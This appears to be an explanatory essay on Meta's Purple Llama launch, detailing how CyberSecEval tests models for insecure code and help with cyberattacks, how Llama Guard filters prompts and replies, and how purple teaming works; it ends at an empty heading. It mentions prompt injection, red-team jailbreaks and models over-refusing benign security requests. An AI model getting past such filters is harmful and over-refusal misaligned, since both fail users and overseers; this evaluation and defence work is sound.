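# Meta's Purple Llama launch of December 2023 and the case for "purple teaming" generative AI

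## What Meta announced on 7 December 2023

Purple Llama is a project in which Meta, which owns Facebook, publishes free tools for testing generative AI and filtering its inputs and outputs. Meta announced it on 7 December 2023 with two releases. CyberSecEval is a set of tests that measure how often a language model (a program that generates text) writes insecure code and helps with cyberattacks. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to label prompts and responses safe or unsafe. Meta published *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) on its AI blog and a shorter version, *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, in its newsroom.

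The "purple" in Purple Llama comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a blue team defends the system, detects attacks and repairs the weaknesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the terms similarly in its glossary, under *Red Team Blue Team Approach*. In purple teaming, the two teams share their findings so that each attack improves the defense. Meta proposed applying this approach to generative AI.

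### Llama 2 and the advice that came with it

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, on its own servers and sold access to the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model under the terms of its licence. The maker of a hosted model can put a filter in front of it, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but each person who runs a copy of an open-weight model decides what safety checks to put around it.

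On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, part of its open-weight Llama family, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023, *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama*). The release included a version for dialogue, Llama 2-Chat, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta argued that openness made the models safer, since outside developers could stress-test them and fix problems together. More than 100 partners supported the launch. By December, Meta was citing over 100 million downloads of Llama models. It did not explain how it counted them, and one developer can download a model many times, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users. But with that many downloads, many copies were running, or could run, outside Meta's control.

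The model's research paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reported that Meta's testing had been in English and could not cover every scenario. It advised developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before deploying an application.

For help with that work, Meta pointed developers to its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a short handbook it published with the model. The guide covers choosing a use for the model, fine-tuning it (training it further on examples suited to the product), dealing with risky inputs and outputs, and giving users a way to report problems. The section on inputs and outputs matters most for Purple Llama. In December, Meta summarised it as recommending that developers check and filter "all inputs and outputs" in line with content guidelines suited to the application.

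The July text is softer than that summary. Meta warned that without safeguards on both inputs and outputs, it is hard to be sure the model will respond properly to hostile prompts. But it presented the filters as optional and described their drawbacks. Blocking certain prompts "may be appropriate", and developers should weigh the safety gain against the loss to the user. A list of forbidden phrases is easy to compile but can restrict a product unreasonably, because a word that is sexual in one setting is medical in another. Classifiers, which judge the meaning of a text, are in Meta's words "the more effective, but also more difficult, approach". For developers who did not want to build one, Meta listed a few existing resources: Microsoft's content filter on its Azure cloud service, a public list of offensive words, and a collection of safety methods for chatbots that included a classifier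 for sensitive topics. Meta had no general-purpose classifier of its own to offer until it released Llama Guard, five months after Llama 2.

CyberSecEval had a forerunner too. In August 2023 Meta (2023) reissued the guide with an addendum for Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for programming. Meta had asked specialists in cybersecurity and malware to judge whether Code Llama would let unskilled people develop malware, and it advised developers to keep their models from producing malicious code. Whereas those specialists had judged a single model, CyberSecEval gave other developers automated tests to run on their own models.

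### What the posts promised

On its AI blog, Meta described Purple Llama as an umbrella project that would, over time, bring together tools and evaluations for developers building with open generative models. Meta wanted to "level the playing field" for those developers and to standardise how the field builds and uses safety tools. The project started with cybersecurity and input/output safeguards, and Meta said more would follow "in the near future".

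Meta called CyberSecEval "what we believe is the first industry-wide set of cybersecurity safety evaluations" for language models. It said that its security experts had helped build the tests and that the tests were based on industry references, including CWE, a public catalogue of types of software weakness, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The blog post also gave a first result that the newsroom version left out. Meta had found "meaningful cybersecurity risks", both in the code that models recommend and in their tendency to comply with malicious requests. Meta claimed only that Llama Guard "performs competitively on common open benchmarks". It had trained the model on a mix of publicly available datasets and hoped developers would adapt it to their own uses.

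Meta named as partners the AI Alliance, which it had helped to found that same week; the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel; the large computing and cloud companies Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud, IBM, Oracle and Dell Technologies; the internet firms Cloudflare and Dropbox; the AI and data companies Hugging Face, Databricks, Scale AI, Anyscale and Together.AI; the consultancy Bain; the telecoms operator Orange; and the industry consortium MLCommons, with "many more to come". Many of them had been partners in the Llama 2 launch. Their roles are unclear. Meta wrote on its AI blog that they "will be partnering with us" and in its newsroom that they were already "working with us", but it did not assign any of them a task, a budget or a date in either place. The list is evidence of little more than large companies' willingness to be associated with the project.

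Meta said it had worked with Papers With Code and HELM to add the new evaluations to their benchmarks. Papers With Code was a website that collected research papers with their code and test results, and HELM is a Stanford project that runs many language models through the same tests. Meta also named the AI safety working group of MLCommons, which develops shared benchmarks, as a collaborator. These collaborations matter for standardisation because a test becomes a standard only when people other than its author run it and publish the scores. The company also announced a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that month, where it planned to share the tools and explain them in technical detail.

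Meta released more tools, as it had promised. By the spring of 2024, the introductory page of its *Purple Llama* code repository listed three additions: a second version of Llama Guard, a filter for insecure code called Code Shield, and CyberSecEval 2. This new edition of the tests also covered prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions to follow. In July 2024 Meta added Prompt Guard, which protects against prompt injection, and a third version of Llama Guard that handled several languages, according to its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024).

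### Washington, the AI Alliance and Meta's own staff

In both posts Meta linked the cybersecurity tests to "the White House commitments". On 21 July 2023, three days after the release of Llama 2, President Biden had brought seven AI companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team their models internally and externally for dangers that included cyber misuse, and to pay particular attention to how a system can help someone discover or exploit vulnerabilities. They also promised to join a forum to develop shared safety standards.

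Meta was careful to say on its AI blog only that the tools would "help address some risks" in the commitments, not that they would fulfil them. CyberSecEval's tests of whether a model assists attackers correspond closely to the passage on cyber misuse. Its tests of insecure code have no counterpart, since the commitments don't cover models that give faulty code to well-meaning programmers. Where the commitments concern particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any already released. Llama 2 was already out, so the red-teaming promise did not cover it, and by publishing tests that anyone could run on it, Meta did something the commitments did not require.

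The US government had moved further by December. On 30 October, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which made "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems a matter of federal policy. The order gave NIST 270 days to produce best practices, including guidelines for red-teaming, according to the American Institute of Physics's *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms*. Lawfare's outline says one part of the order dealt with the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" that are widely available, as Llama is. The term covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at dangerous tasks, such as powerful offensive cyber operations, or that someone could easily modify to be so. The largest Llama 2 model was big enough to qualify, though it may not have been capable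 enough. A model that meets these criteria counts even if its maker supplies safeguards, so adding a filter like Llama Guard would not exempt it.

Meta did not mention the order in either post, but Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) connected the launch to White House worries that chatbots and open models would lead to dangerous misuse.

Meta named the AI Alliance as a partner two days after the alliance formed. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, reported its formation on 5 December as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. In its launch statement, the alliance described itself as a group of companies, universities and research agencies that support open innovation in AI, and listed a catalogue of "vetted safety, security and trust tools" among its first aims. Purple Llama fits that aim well, and SiliconANGLE (2023)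 described it as one of the first steps towards the alliance's goals, though Meta presented it as its own project.

Nine of the 19 organisations that Meta named individually as Purple Llama partners also appear on the AI Alliance's list of members. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are not on that list, which Constellation Research's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance* (2023) called "the catch". Meta named all three as partners on Purple Llama's safety tools (Google through its cloud business), although they had stayed out of the wider campaign for open AI.

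Meta had also just reorganised its safety staff. On 18 November, less than three weeks before the launch, it confirmed that it was dispersing its Responsible AI team among other groups, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (2023). Most were to join the generative AI organisation and some were to go to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted these people closer to the development of its core products and technologies, and that they would continue to work on preventing harms from AI. It did not connect the change with Purple Llama, then or in the December posts.

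### What "licensed permissively" meant

Meta promised that the components of Purple Llama would be "licensed permissively", for research and for commercial use. Programmers call a licence permissive if it lets anyone use, change and sell the software and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. The MIT licence is a standard example, and Meta did release CyberSecEval under it.

Llama Guard came under different terms. Hugging Face's *LlamaGuard-7b* repository, which holds the first weights, lists the licence as "llama2", the one Meta wrote for Llama 2 itself, and includes a separate use policy. The licence allows free commercial use and lets people own their modifications to the model, but it also has conditions that no permissive software licence would contain. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out must ask Meta for a separate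 licence. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. A public database of software licences files Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) under "Proprietary Free".

The licence also forbids using the Llama materials, or their output, to improve any large language model outside the Llama 2 family. Llama Guard outputs safety labels, so on a plain reading, a developer could run it as a filter around any model but could not use its labels to clean a competing model's training data or to train that model to refuse dangerous requests.

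## How CyberSecEval and Llama Guard worked and what they measured

Developers run CyberSecEval to score a model, and run Llama Guard alongside a model in use to catch unsafe messages. Meta's researchers published a paper on each tool. The measurements in these papers cover models from 2023 and are now out of date, but researchers still use some of the methods. For example, CyberSecEval is the main benchmark in *CAT-RAG* (2026), which presents a system for making generated code more secure.

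### Testing for insecure code

A program that works can still be open to attack. In C, for instance, the function strcpy copies text into a block of memory without checking that it fits, so an attacker who supplies text that is too long may be able to take over the program. Language models learn from code that contains many such mistakes. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tests how often models repeat them.

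CyberSecEval's main instrument was the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for recognising 50 types of weakness from the CWE catalogue. It covers C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Rust, Python, Java and PHP. The detector uses static analysis, searching the text of the code for known bad patterns without running it. It can therefore handle the incomplete fragments that models often write. But the patterns it flags are not always vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit.

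To build the tests, Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector over a large collection of open-source code. They used the flawed passages it found for two kinds of test. In an autocomplete test, the model receives the ten lines before the flaw and continues from there. In an instruction test, the model receives a request in plain English, which another language model has written from the flawed passage and the lines around it. The detector then checks the new code, and the model passes if the detector finds nothing. The overall score is the share of tests passed:

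$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{autocomplete passes} + \text{instruction passes}}{N_a + N_i}$$

Here $N_a$ and $N_i$ are the numbers of autocomplete and instruction tests.

The researchers ran the tests on seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. On average, the models suggested insecure code in 30% of the tests. Code Llama 34B Instruct, which they called the most capable coding model they tested, did so in 25%. Every test comes from a place where the detector had flagged a human programmer's code, so the tests concentrate on situations where mistakes are likely, and the percentages do not measure how much of the models' overall output was insecure.

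The detector also makes errors, which the researchers measured by labelling 50 of the models' answers per language by hand. Its precision was 96%, meaning that 96% of the answers it flagged were insecure. Its recall was 79%, meaning that it flagged 79% of the insecure answers. The paper does not correct the 30% for these errors. If the hand-labelled answers are representative of all the answers, the detector correctly flagged about 28.8% of answers (96% of 30%). Those make up 79% of the insecure answers, so the true rate is about 0.288 / 0.79, or 36%.

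The detector's accuracy figures may not be representative of code in general. The tests come from passages that already matched one of Meta's rules, so a model that repeats the original mistake tends to produce the kind of flaw the detector can find. Static analysis did far worse in an earlier test of code from GitHub's Copilot assistant, cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026). A different static analyser found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while human inspectors found it in 74%.

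Some of the tests also have little to do with security. *SECODEPLT* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark, used a language model to judge whether CyberSecEval's Python prompts described situations in which the weakness being tested mattered. The model judged 68% of the prompts relevant, but only 4 of 30 for one weakness, the use of predictable random numbers. Predictable numbers are dangerous in a program that generates passwords but harmless in one that shuffles a playlist, and a short extract often doesn't show which kind of program it came from. The researchers had an interest in finding fault with a competitor and relied on a language model's judgment, though they report that other models gave consistent results. If they are right, some of the "insecure" code in Meta's 30% posed no danger in context.

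### Did better coding models write less secure code?

Bhatt and colleagues put the most emphasis on their finding that models with more coding ability did worse on the security tests. They saw this pattern in both kinds of test and within individual programming languages. They speculated that a model that learns more from its training data also picks up more of the insecure coding practices in it.

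Two other explanations are possible. A weak model may pass because its code is too useless to contain a recognisable flaw. The researchers knew this and added a measure of code quality, BLEU, which scores how closely a model's answer matches the original code. But the original code is the flawed code from which they made the test, so an answer that matches it closely is more likely to contain the same flaw. A link between high "quality" and low security is therefore partly built into the comparison.

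Newer studies avoid this problem by running the code. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on 119 programming tasks, with 100 attempts at each. They checked first whether each program did what the task asked, and then whether it withstood an attack. In all seven model families, the newest large model produced working, secure code more often than the earliest one tested. For example, 69% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs worked, compared with 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and the share that was also secure rose by about as much. In 13 of 22 comparisons between large models and smaller, cheaper ones from the same makers, the share of programs that worked but were insecure did not differ significantly. The smaller model did worse in eight of the other nine.

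That is nearly the opposite of Meta's finding, but the study used different models and tests, so it doesn't prove that Meta misread the models of 2023. The study also contains examples of the danger Meta had in mind. On one task, older models used a plain text search, while the newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a more powerful search that an attacker can exploit to exhaust the computer's resources.

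The leading models write insecure code less often than they used to, but they still write some. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), about 30% of the code from the tested models was insecure. *SPLASH* (2026) reported that 24% to 60% of the working programs from 11 open models were insecure. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, the figure was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Santos de Moura and colleagues reported worse results for the leading models. At a single attempt, 13% of all programs from GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro worked but were insecure.

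### Testing for help with attacks

The other half of CyberSecEval tests whether a model will help with cyberattacks. It has 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, such as finding potential targets on a network, avoiding detection and stealing data. Meta's offensive security specialists wrote sentence fragments, which the researchers combined into full requests. A Llama 2 chat model then rewrote these to make them more varied and complex.

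Bhatt and colleagues collected three answers to each prompt and scored them automatically. A simple text-matching program first picked out refusals. For each remaining answer, Llama 2 70B Chat generated an explanation of what the answer could mean for an attack, and Code Llama 13B then classified the answer by whether it would help an attacker. The score is the share of all answers classified as helpful. The researchers checked 465 answers by hand and found that the procedure had 94% precision and 84% recall.

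The models complied with about half of the requests. The paper gives the average as 53% in its introduction and conclusion but 52% in its results section, and Meta later used 52%. The correction used above for insecure code would raise 52% to about 58%. Code Llama models helped more often than Llama 2 models. The researchers suggested that the Code Llama models were better able to help and had possibly received less safety training.

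"Purple Llama CyberSecEval" describes its results confusingly in places. It says that models refused more often when a request could have an innocent purpose, but also that they refused most often on hiding from defenders and running hostile code, and were more helpful with "more ambiguous" requests such as scanning a network for machines. The second statement fits the usual aim of safety training much better. Another sentence, read literally, says the Llama models refused more than 61% of requests in every category, which is hard to reconcile with an average compliance of 52%.

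A deeper problem with counting every helpful answer as a failure is that some of the requests could be legitimate. The researchers say they tested "openly malicious requests", but some of their prompts present the user as a researcher or security tester asking for a harmless demonstration, as security staff do every day. Four months later, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that many of the prompts could pass as either safe or unsafe. It added innocent requests that merely look suspicious and measured how often models refused them. Several models refused fewer than 15%, but Code Llama 70B refused 70%. A model that refuses this often looks good on the original test but would be of little use to a security team.

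The same paper reported that average compliance with the original attack prompts had fallen from 52% to 28%. Bhatt and colleagues took this as a sign that the industry was paying more attention to the risk. They had tested a different group of models, including Llama 3 and Google's Gemini Pro, so the choice of models may explain part of the fall.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 collections of prompts that ask for malicious code. None of them, including CyberSecEval, came with a standard measure of how far independent judges agreed on what counts as a refusal. The paper recommends panels of judge models from several companies, since a model may be biased when it judges answers from models trained like itself. Meta used two of its own models to judge answers that came largely from its own models. The hand check offers some protection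 against this bias, but Meta did not report how many people labelled each answer or whether they agreed. The paper also warns against comparing refusal rates from different collections, because the prompts and scoring differ too much, so a 52% compliance rate on CyberSecEval can't be compared with a figure from another test.

Bhatt and colleagues admitted several limits of their own:

- All the prompts were in English.
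- Each test was a single exchange, so a user could not refine the code over several messages or split an attack into innocent-looking steps.
- The models may have seen some of the open-source code during training. The researchers recorded where each passage came from so that developers could keep it out of future training data.
- Nobody checked whether the pieces of attack code would combine into a working attack.

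### Was it the first "industry-wide" set of tests?

Meta's "first industry-wide" claim comes from its blog post. The paper makes the more modest claim that the tests are the "most comprehensive" to date, and it lists eight earlier studies that had tested the security of generated code.

The best known of these is *Asleep at the Keyboard*, which Pearce and colleagues published in 2022. They wrote prompts by hand for Python, C and the hardware language Verilog, and found that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable. Other researchers, including the makers of the StarCoder model, had already reused their tests. Also in 2022, Siddiq and Santos published SecurityEval, which has 130 Python samples covering 75 types of weakness, according to *LLMSecCode* (2024). CyberSecEval covers 50 types, but in eight languages.

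Unlike any of the earlier studies on Meta's list, CyberSecEval covered PHP, JavaScript, C# and Rust, and it drew its tests automatically from real flawed code, which let Meta work at a larger scale. *SECODEPLT* lists CyberSecEval at about 5,000 test items, against 280 for CodeLMSec, another 2023 benchmark. It also notes that nobody had validated CyberSecEval's items by hand.

Meta's list also includes no earlier test of whether models help attackers. It omits AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released in July 2023 for research on defeating models' safety training. Young and Moody count 129 requests for malicious programs among the 520.

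Others had already tested the security of generated code and published requests for malicious code to see whether models refused them, but Meta has a good case for having been first to combine the two in one large automated suite. The term "industry-wide" is harder to defend, because Meta's own staff designed the tests and tried them on models from two companies, and no other company had adopted them on launch day.

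### How Llama Guard reads a conversation

CyberSecEval can show a developer that a model gives dangerous answers, but it does nothing to stop them. Llama Guard can stop some, though it was built for a wider range of harms and has no category for cyberattacks. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained it to recognise six:

- violence and hate
- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons
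- regulated or controlled substances, such as illegal drugs
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning, which covers crimes that fit none of the other categories

Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, which the researchers chose because it is cheap to run. Its input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's replies, the conversation itself, and the format for the answer. The answer starts with "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the categories violated.

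One of the paper's examples shows why Llama Guard assesses user messages and chatbot replies separately. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under the criminal planning category. Existing filters, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective, did not distinguish between users' messages and chatbots' replies.

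Developers often need a score as well as a label. A language model writes in units called tokens, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the probability it gives to "unsafe" as its first token can serve as a risk score from 0 to 1. A developer can block everything above 0.5, or set a lower threshold, which catches more unsafe messages but also causes more false alarms.

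The training data began with prompts from the AI company Anthropic's harmlessness dataset. The researchers kept the first message of each conversation and had a Llama model write new replies, some helpful and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and gave it a category. The researchers used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. The categories are very uneven in size. Criminal planning has 3,915 prompts, while suicide and self-harm has 89, of which only about 22 would have been left for testing.

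The researchers also wanted to let developers change the rules without retraining the model. In some training examples, they removed the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This trained Llama Guard to judge by the categories it was given. The developer of a medical chatbot could, for example, delete the category on drugs.

### What the Llama Guard scores show

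Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with the OpenAI and Perspective services by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). As a developer lowers the threshold for blocking, recall rises and precision usually falls. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes the filter's performance in one number. A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that guesses at random scores about the share of unsafe items in the data, so scores on different datasets are not comparable.

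| Test data | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own test set is weak evidence that it was the better filter. The test items came from the same source as its training data, and the same team had labelled them by the same rules. The other two filters were built for different rules. About two thirds of the unsafe prompts in Meta's data concern criminal planning, drugs or weapons, and neither competitor had a category for any of these. The OpenAI service scored 0.035 on weapons prompts, mostly because OpenAI had not designed it to detect them.

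OpenAI's dataset of 1,680 prompts gave OpenAI's own service the advantage. Llama Guard had to apply OpenAI's categories, which it knew only from short descriptions in its input, but it came within 0.009 of that service's score. When the researchers added two to four examples for each category, Llama Guard's score rose to 0.872, above that of OpenAI's service. These results are much better support for Meta's claim that Llama Guard "performs competitively". ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots, gave none of the three systems a built-in advantage. Llama Guard did best on it, but all three scored poorly.

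AUPRC does not show how a filter performs at the threshold a developer picks, but the paper's appendix gives results at a threshold of 0.5. On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard had a precision of 88% and a recall of 86%. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built as a filter, caught more of the unsafe prompts (95% recall) but raised more false alarms (72% precision).

Llama Guard's precision of 88% would fall in an ordinary product, where far fewer prompts are unsafe than the nearly half in Meta's data. The published figures imply that it flagged about 11% of the safe prompts, although the paper does not calculate this rate. If a chatbot received 10,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, Llama Guard would catch 86 of the unsafe prompts at the same error rates but also flag about 1,100 safe ones. About 7% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe. The real figure would probably be higher, since everyday questions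 are easier to recognise as safe than prompts from a dataset about harm, but a developer would need to measure it on the product's own traffic.

Inan and colleagues warned that nearly all the training data was in English, that their labels did not cover every case, and that prompt injection might get past the filter.

Few independent results exist for the original Llama Guard. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a large test of safety filters, the original model raised no false alarms on a set of legal material, while Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 90% of the safe items. This result alone is not evidence that the original was more accurate, because a filter that never flags anything would also raise no false alarms.

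Most later studies test Llama Guard's successors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged only 4.8% of safe ones. WildGuard, a competing filter of similar size, missed 10.9% and wrongly flagged 13.1%. General-purpose language models missed 18.2% on average and wrongly flagged 32.9%. *CourtGuard* (2026) reported that its own system was about 10% more accurate than Llama Guard 4 across eight benchmarks. These results are weak evidence of the 2023 model's accuracy, but they show that Meta's later filters had lost any clear lead over their competitors.

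## Meta's case for pairing attack with defense and sharing the tools

When Meta launched Purple Llama, it argued that making generative AI safe takes attack and defense together, and that companies should share their safety tools openly. A developer can accept either claim without the other. A company could pair its attackers with its defenders in private, or it could publish a test and a filter that two teams had built separately.

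Meta argued for the first claim in a few sentences under the heading "Why purple?". It wrote that developers must both attack and defend to "truly mitigate" the challenges of generative AI, and that the "same ethos" behind purple teaming in security applies to AI. Meta did not explain its reasoning, but there is a good case for the claim. People can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, so defenders who never see real attacks have to guess which ones to prepare for. Attacking alone finds a model's failures but doesn't fix them. Fixes also need to be tested with new attacks, because a model that has learned to refuse one wording may still answer another.

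To explain why it shared the tools, Meta wrote that people who build AI cannot meet the challenges of AI "in a vacuum" and that it wanted to "level the playing field". Part of the argument concerns resources. Meta could pay security specialists to write attacks and label thousands of messages, but a five-person company building on Llama 2 could not. Once Meta has done the work, giving away another copy of the tools costs almost nothing.

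Meta also argued that the field needs shared standards. If every company grades its own model with private tests, nobody can compare the results, and a company can choose the test that makes its model look best. Joseph Spisak, Meta's director of product management for generative AI, told Axios on launch day that there was "no real ground truth" in evaluating these models and that the field needed to "build a community to help standardize these things". Meta's own tests had the same problem, since there was no agreed right answer to check them against.

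This argument supports sharing safety tools but doesn't settle whether a company should release its models. A company with a closed model can still publish its tests and filters. Meta presented Purple Llama as part of its open approach to AI, but its policies on tools and models later diverged.

### How purple teaming works in computer security

The European Central Bank (ECB) has published detailed guidance on purple teaming as part of TIBER-EU, a European framework for tests in which a red team attacks an organisation's live systems using intelligence about real attackers. More than 75 of these tests had taken place by August 2022, according to the ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022).

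Three parties take part besides the red and blue teams. A threat intelligence provider advises on which attackers and techniques to imitate, a control team runs the test and manages its risks, and a test manager checks that everyone follows the framework. In the main part of the test, which lasts at least twelve weeks, the blue team does not know that the attack is a test, so its response shows whether it would notice a real one.

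Purple teaming supplements this secret phase. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows it during the attack only as a last resort, for example when the blue team has discovered the test or when continuing in secret could disrupt a critical service. In one method, called "catch-and-release", the blue team reports each suspicious sign to the red team, which confirms whether it was responsible. The blue team then unblocks the account or machine so that the test can continue. After the attack, the guidance requires a purple teaming exercise within ten weeks.

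In that later exercise, the teams can replay the attack. The red team repeats each technique while the blue team reports what its own tools show, and together they work out a better defense. The ECB lists several kinds of failure they might find. An attack may have left no trace in the logs, left one that nobody noticed, or set off an alert that staff mishandled. The first calls for better logging, the second for a new detection rule and the third for better procedures. The teams often need to compare records to tell which failure occurred.

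Suppose, for example, that a red team uses a stolen password to copy 40,000 customer records from a bank over two nights, and the blue team sees nothing. If the teams work separately, the red team reports the theft, the blue team reports a quiet week, and the bank still has to work out what went wrong. In a purple teaming exercise, they could proceed like this:

1. The red team copies the records again while the blue team watches the logs. The copying appears there, but no rule flags it.
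2. The blue team writes a rule that raises an alert when one account reads more than 1,000 records in an hour.
3. The red team repeats the attack and sets off the alert. It then slows down to 900 records an hour, and no alert comes.
4. The blue team adds a daily limit, and the red team tries to get around that.

The bank gets a rule that its defenders have already tested against attackers who knew how it worked, which it would not get from running a red team and a blue team separately.

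Others had applied the colour scheme to AI before Meta. The researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed "violet teaming" in March 2023, and *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (Titus and Russell, 2023) developed the idea that August. Violet teaming adds concern for the public interest to purple teaming. A violet team also asks how people and institutions will use a system and how it will affect them, and it uses AI to build protections into the design. For instance, a model that designs proteins could screen each sequence for hazards while generating it.

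Four months before Meta's launch, Titus and Russell wrote that there is "rarely much confusion" when someone suggests purple teaming a technical system such as a large language model. They evidently regarded the idea as familiar. But they doubted purple teaming was enough, because AI systems keep changing as developers retrain them on new data.

### Did the first release pair attack with defense?

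The two tools in Purple Llama's first release dealt with different risks. CyberSecEval tests for insecure code and cyberattacks, which none of Llama Guard's categories covers.

Meta could have connected Llama Guard and CyberSecEval by adding a cyberattack category to Llama Guard, running CyberSecEval's 1,000 attack requests through the filter, retraining it on the ones it missed, and then writing new requests to get past it. Neither launch paper reports using one tool's findings to improve the other.

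The closest link between attack and defense is that Meta's red team labelled Llama Guard's training data, so people experienced in attacking models helped build the defense. But they labelled a prepared set of messages, which is different from attacking the finished filter and reporting what got through.

Meta described an "ethos" and called the two tools a "first step". Developers could already use CyberSecEval to measure insecure code, and by the spring of 2024 Meta had added Code Shield, which let them block it while a model was in use.

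The third version of CyberSecEval added tests of whether a model could run phishing conversations and carry out cyberattacks on its own. The fourth, according to Meta's *Llama Protections*, also measures how well AI systems defend. Its AutoPatchBench tests whether an AI system can repair vulnerabilities automatically, and its CyberSOCEval tests whether one can do the work of a security operations centre, such as recognising malicious activity in system logs. Meta says in its documentation that it wants the tests to encourage the development of better tools for defenders. However, measuring both attack and defense does not by itself make one improve the other.

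The clearest examples of attacks leading to repairs come from Meta's own products. An outside red team found a handful of working jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, in Meta's new flagship model, Muse Spark, before its launch in April 2026. Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant before the launch, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes similar work on Muse, a personal agent that can act on a user's email and calendar. Meta strengthened Muse against problems found by red teams and by outside researchers in a private bug bounty programme. In September, Meta opened the programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000.

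These examples support the first claim, but they also show how much harder the loop is for an open-weight model. Meta could fix the assistant because it runs the assistant. But people who download a model have to find and fix the weaknesses in their own copies, which is perhaps the best reason to give them the tools.

### Who took up the tools

The strongest evidence of outside adoption comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which was not among Meta's launch partners but has adapted CyberSecEval 4 for its own public collection of AI tests. The institute's *CyberSecEval 4* page says the collection leaves out two tests, including the one for automatic repairs, because the institute's versions are still prototypes. An outside evaluator is therefore running Meta's tests and deciding for itself which are ready to use, much as Spisak had hoped.

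Meta also fitted Llama Guard 2 to an outside standard, a set of safety categories published by MLCommons. Shared categories make it easier to compare filters fairly than it was in 2023, when each filter followed its own rules.

Other companies have worked on later tools or distributed them. The security company CrowdStrike worked with Meta on CyberSOCEval. Nvidia, a partner from the start, offers the latest Llama Guard for commercial use, according to Nvidia's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Meta also says it is working with AT&T, Bell Canada and Zendesk to help organisations defend their systems.

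Other signs of adoption are weaker. By June 2026, about 4,200 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked the Purple Llama repository and 739 had made their own copies, according to Meta's GitHub page. These figures show interest, but people can bookmark a tool without ever running it. In May 2026, Meta still said on its Llama Protections page that it had worked with HELM and Papers With Code to add its tests to their benchmarks, in nearly the same words as in 2023. Meta still called the AI Alliance "newly formed" there and gave no results from those collaborations.

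None of this shows whether small developers, who had the most to gain from shared tools, use them or have safer products because of them. Cost should not be a great obstacle, since, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 runs on a single graphics processor. But a small team still needs someone to choose the categories, set the threshold and check the tool's errors on its own product.

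### Are Meta's models and safety tools still open?

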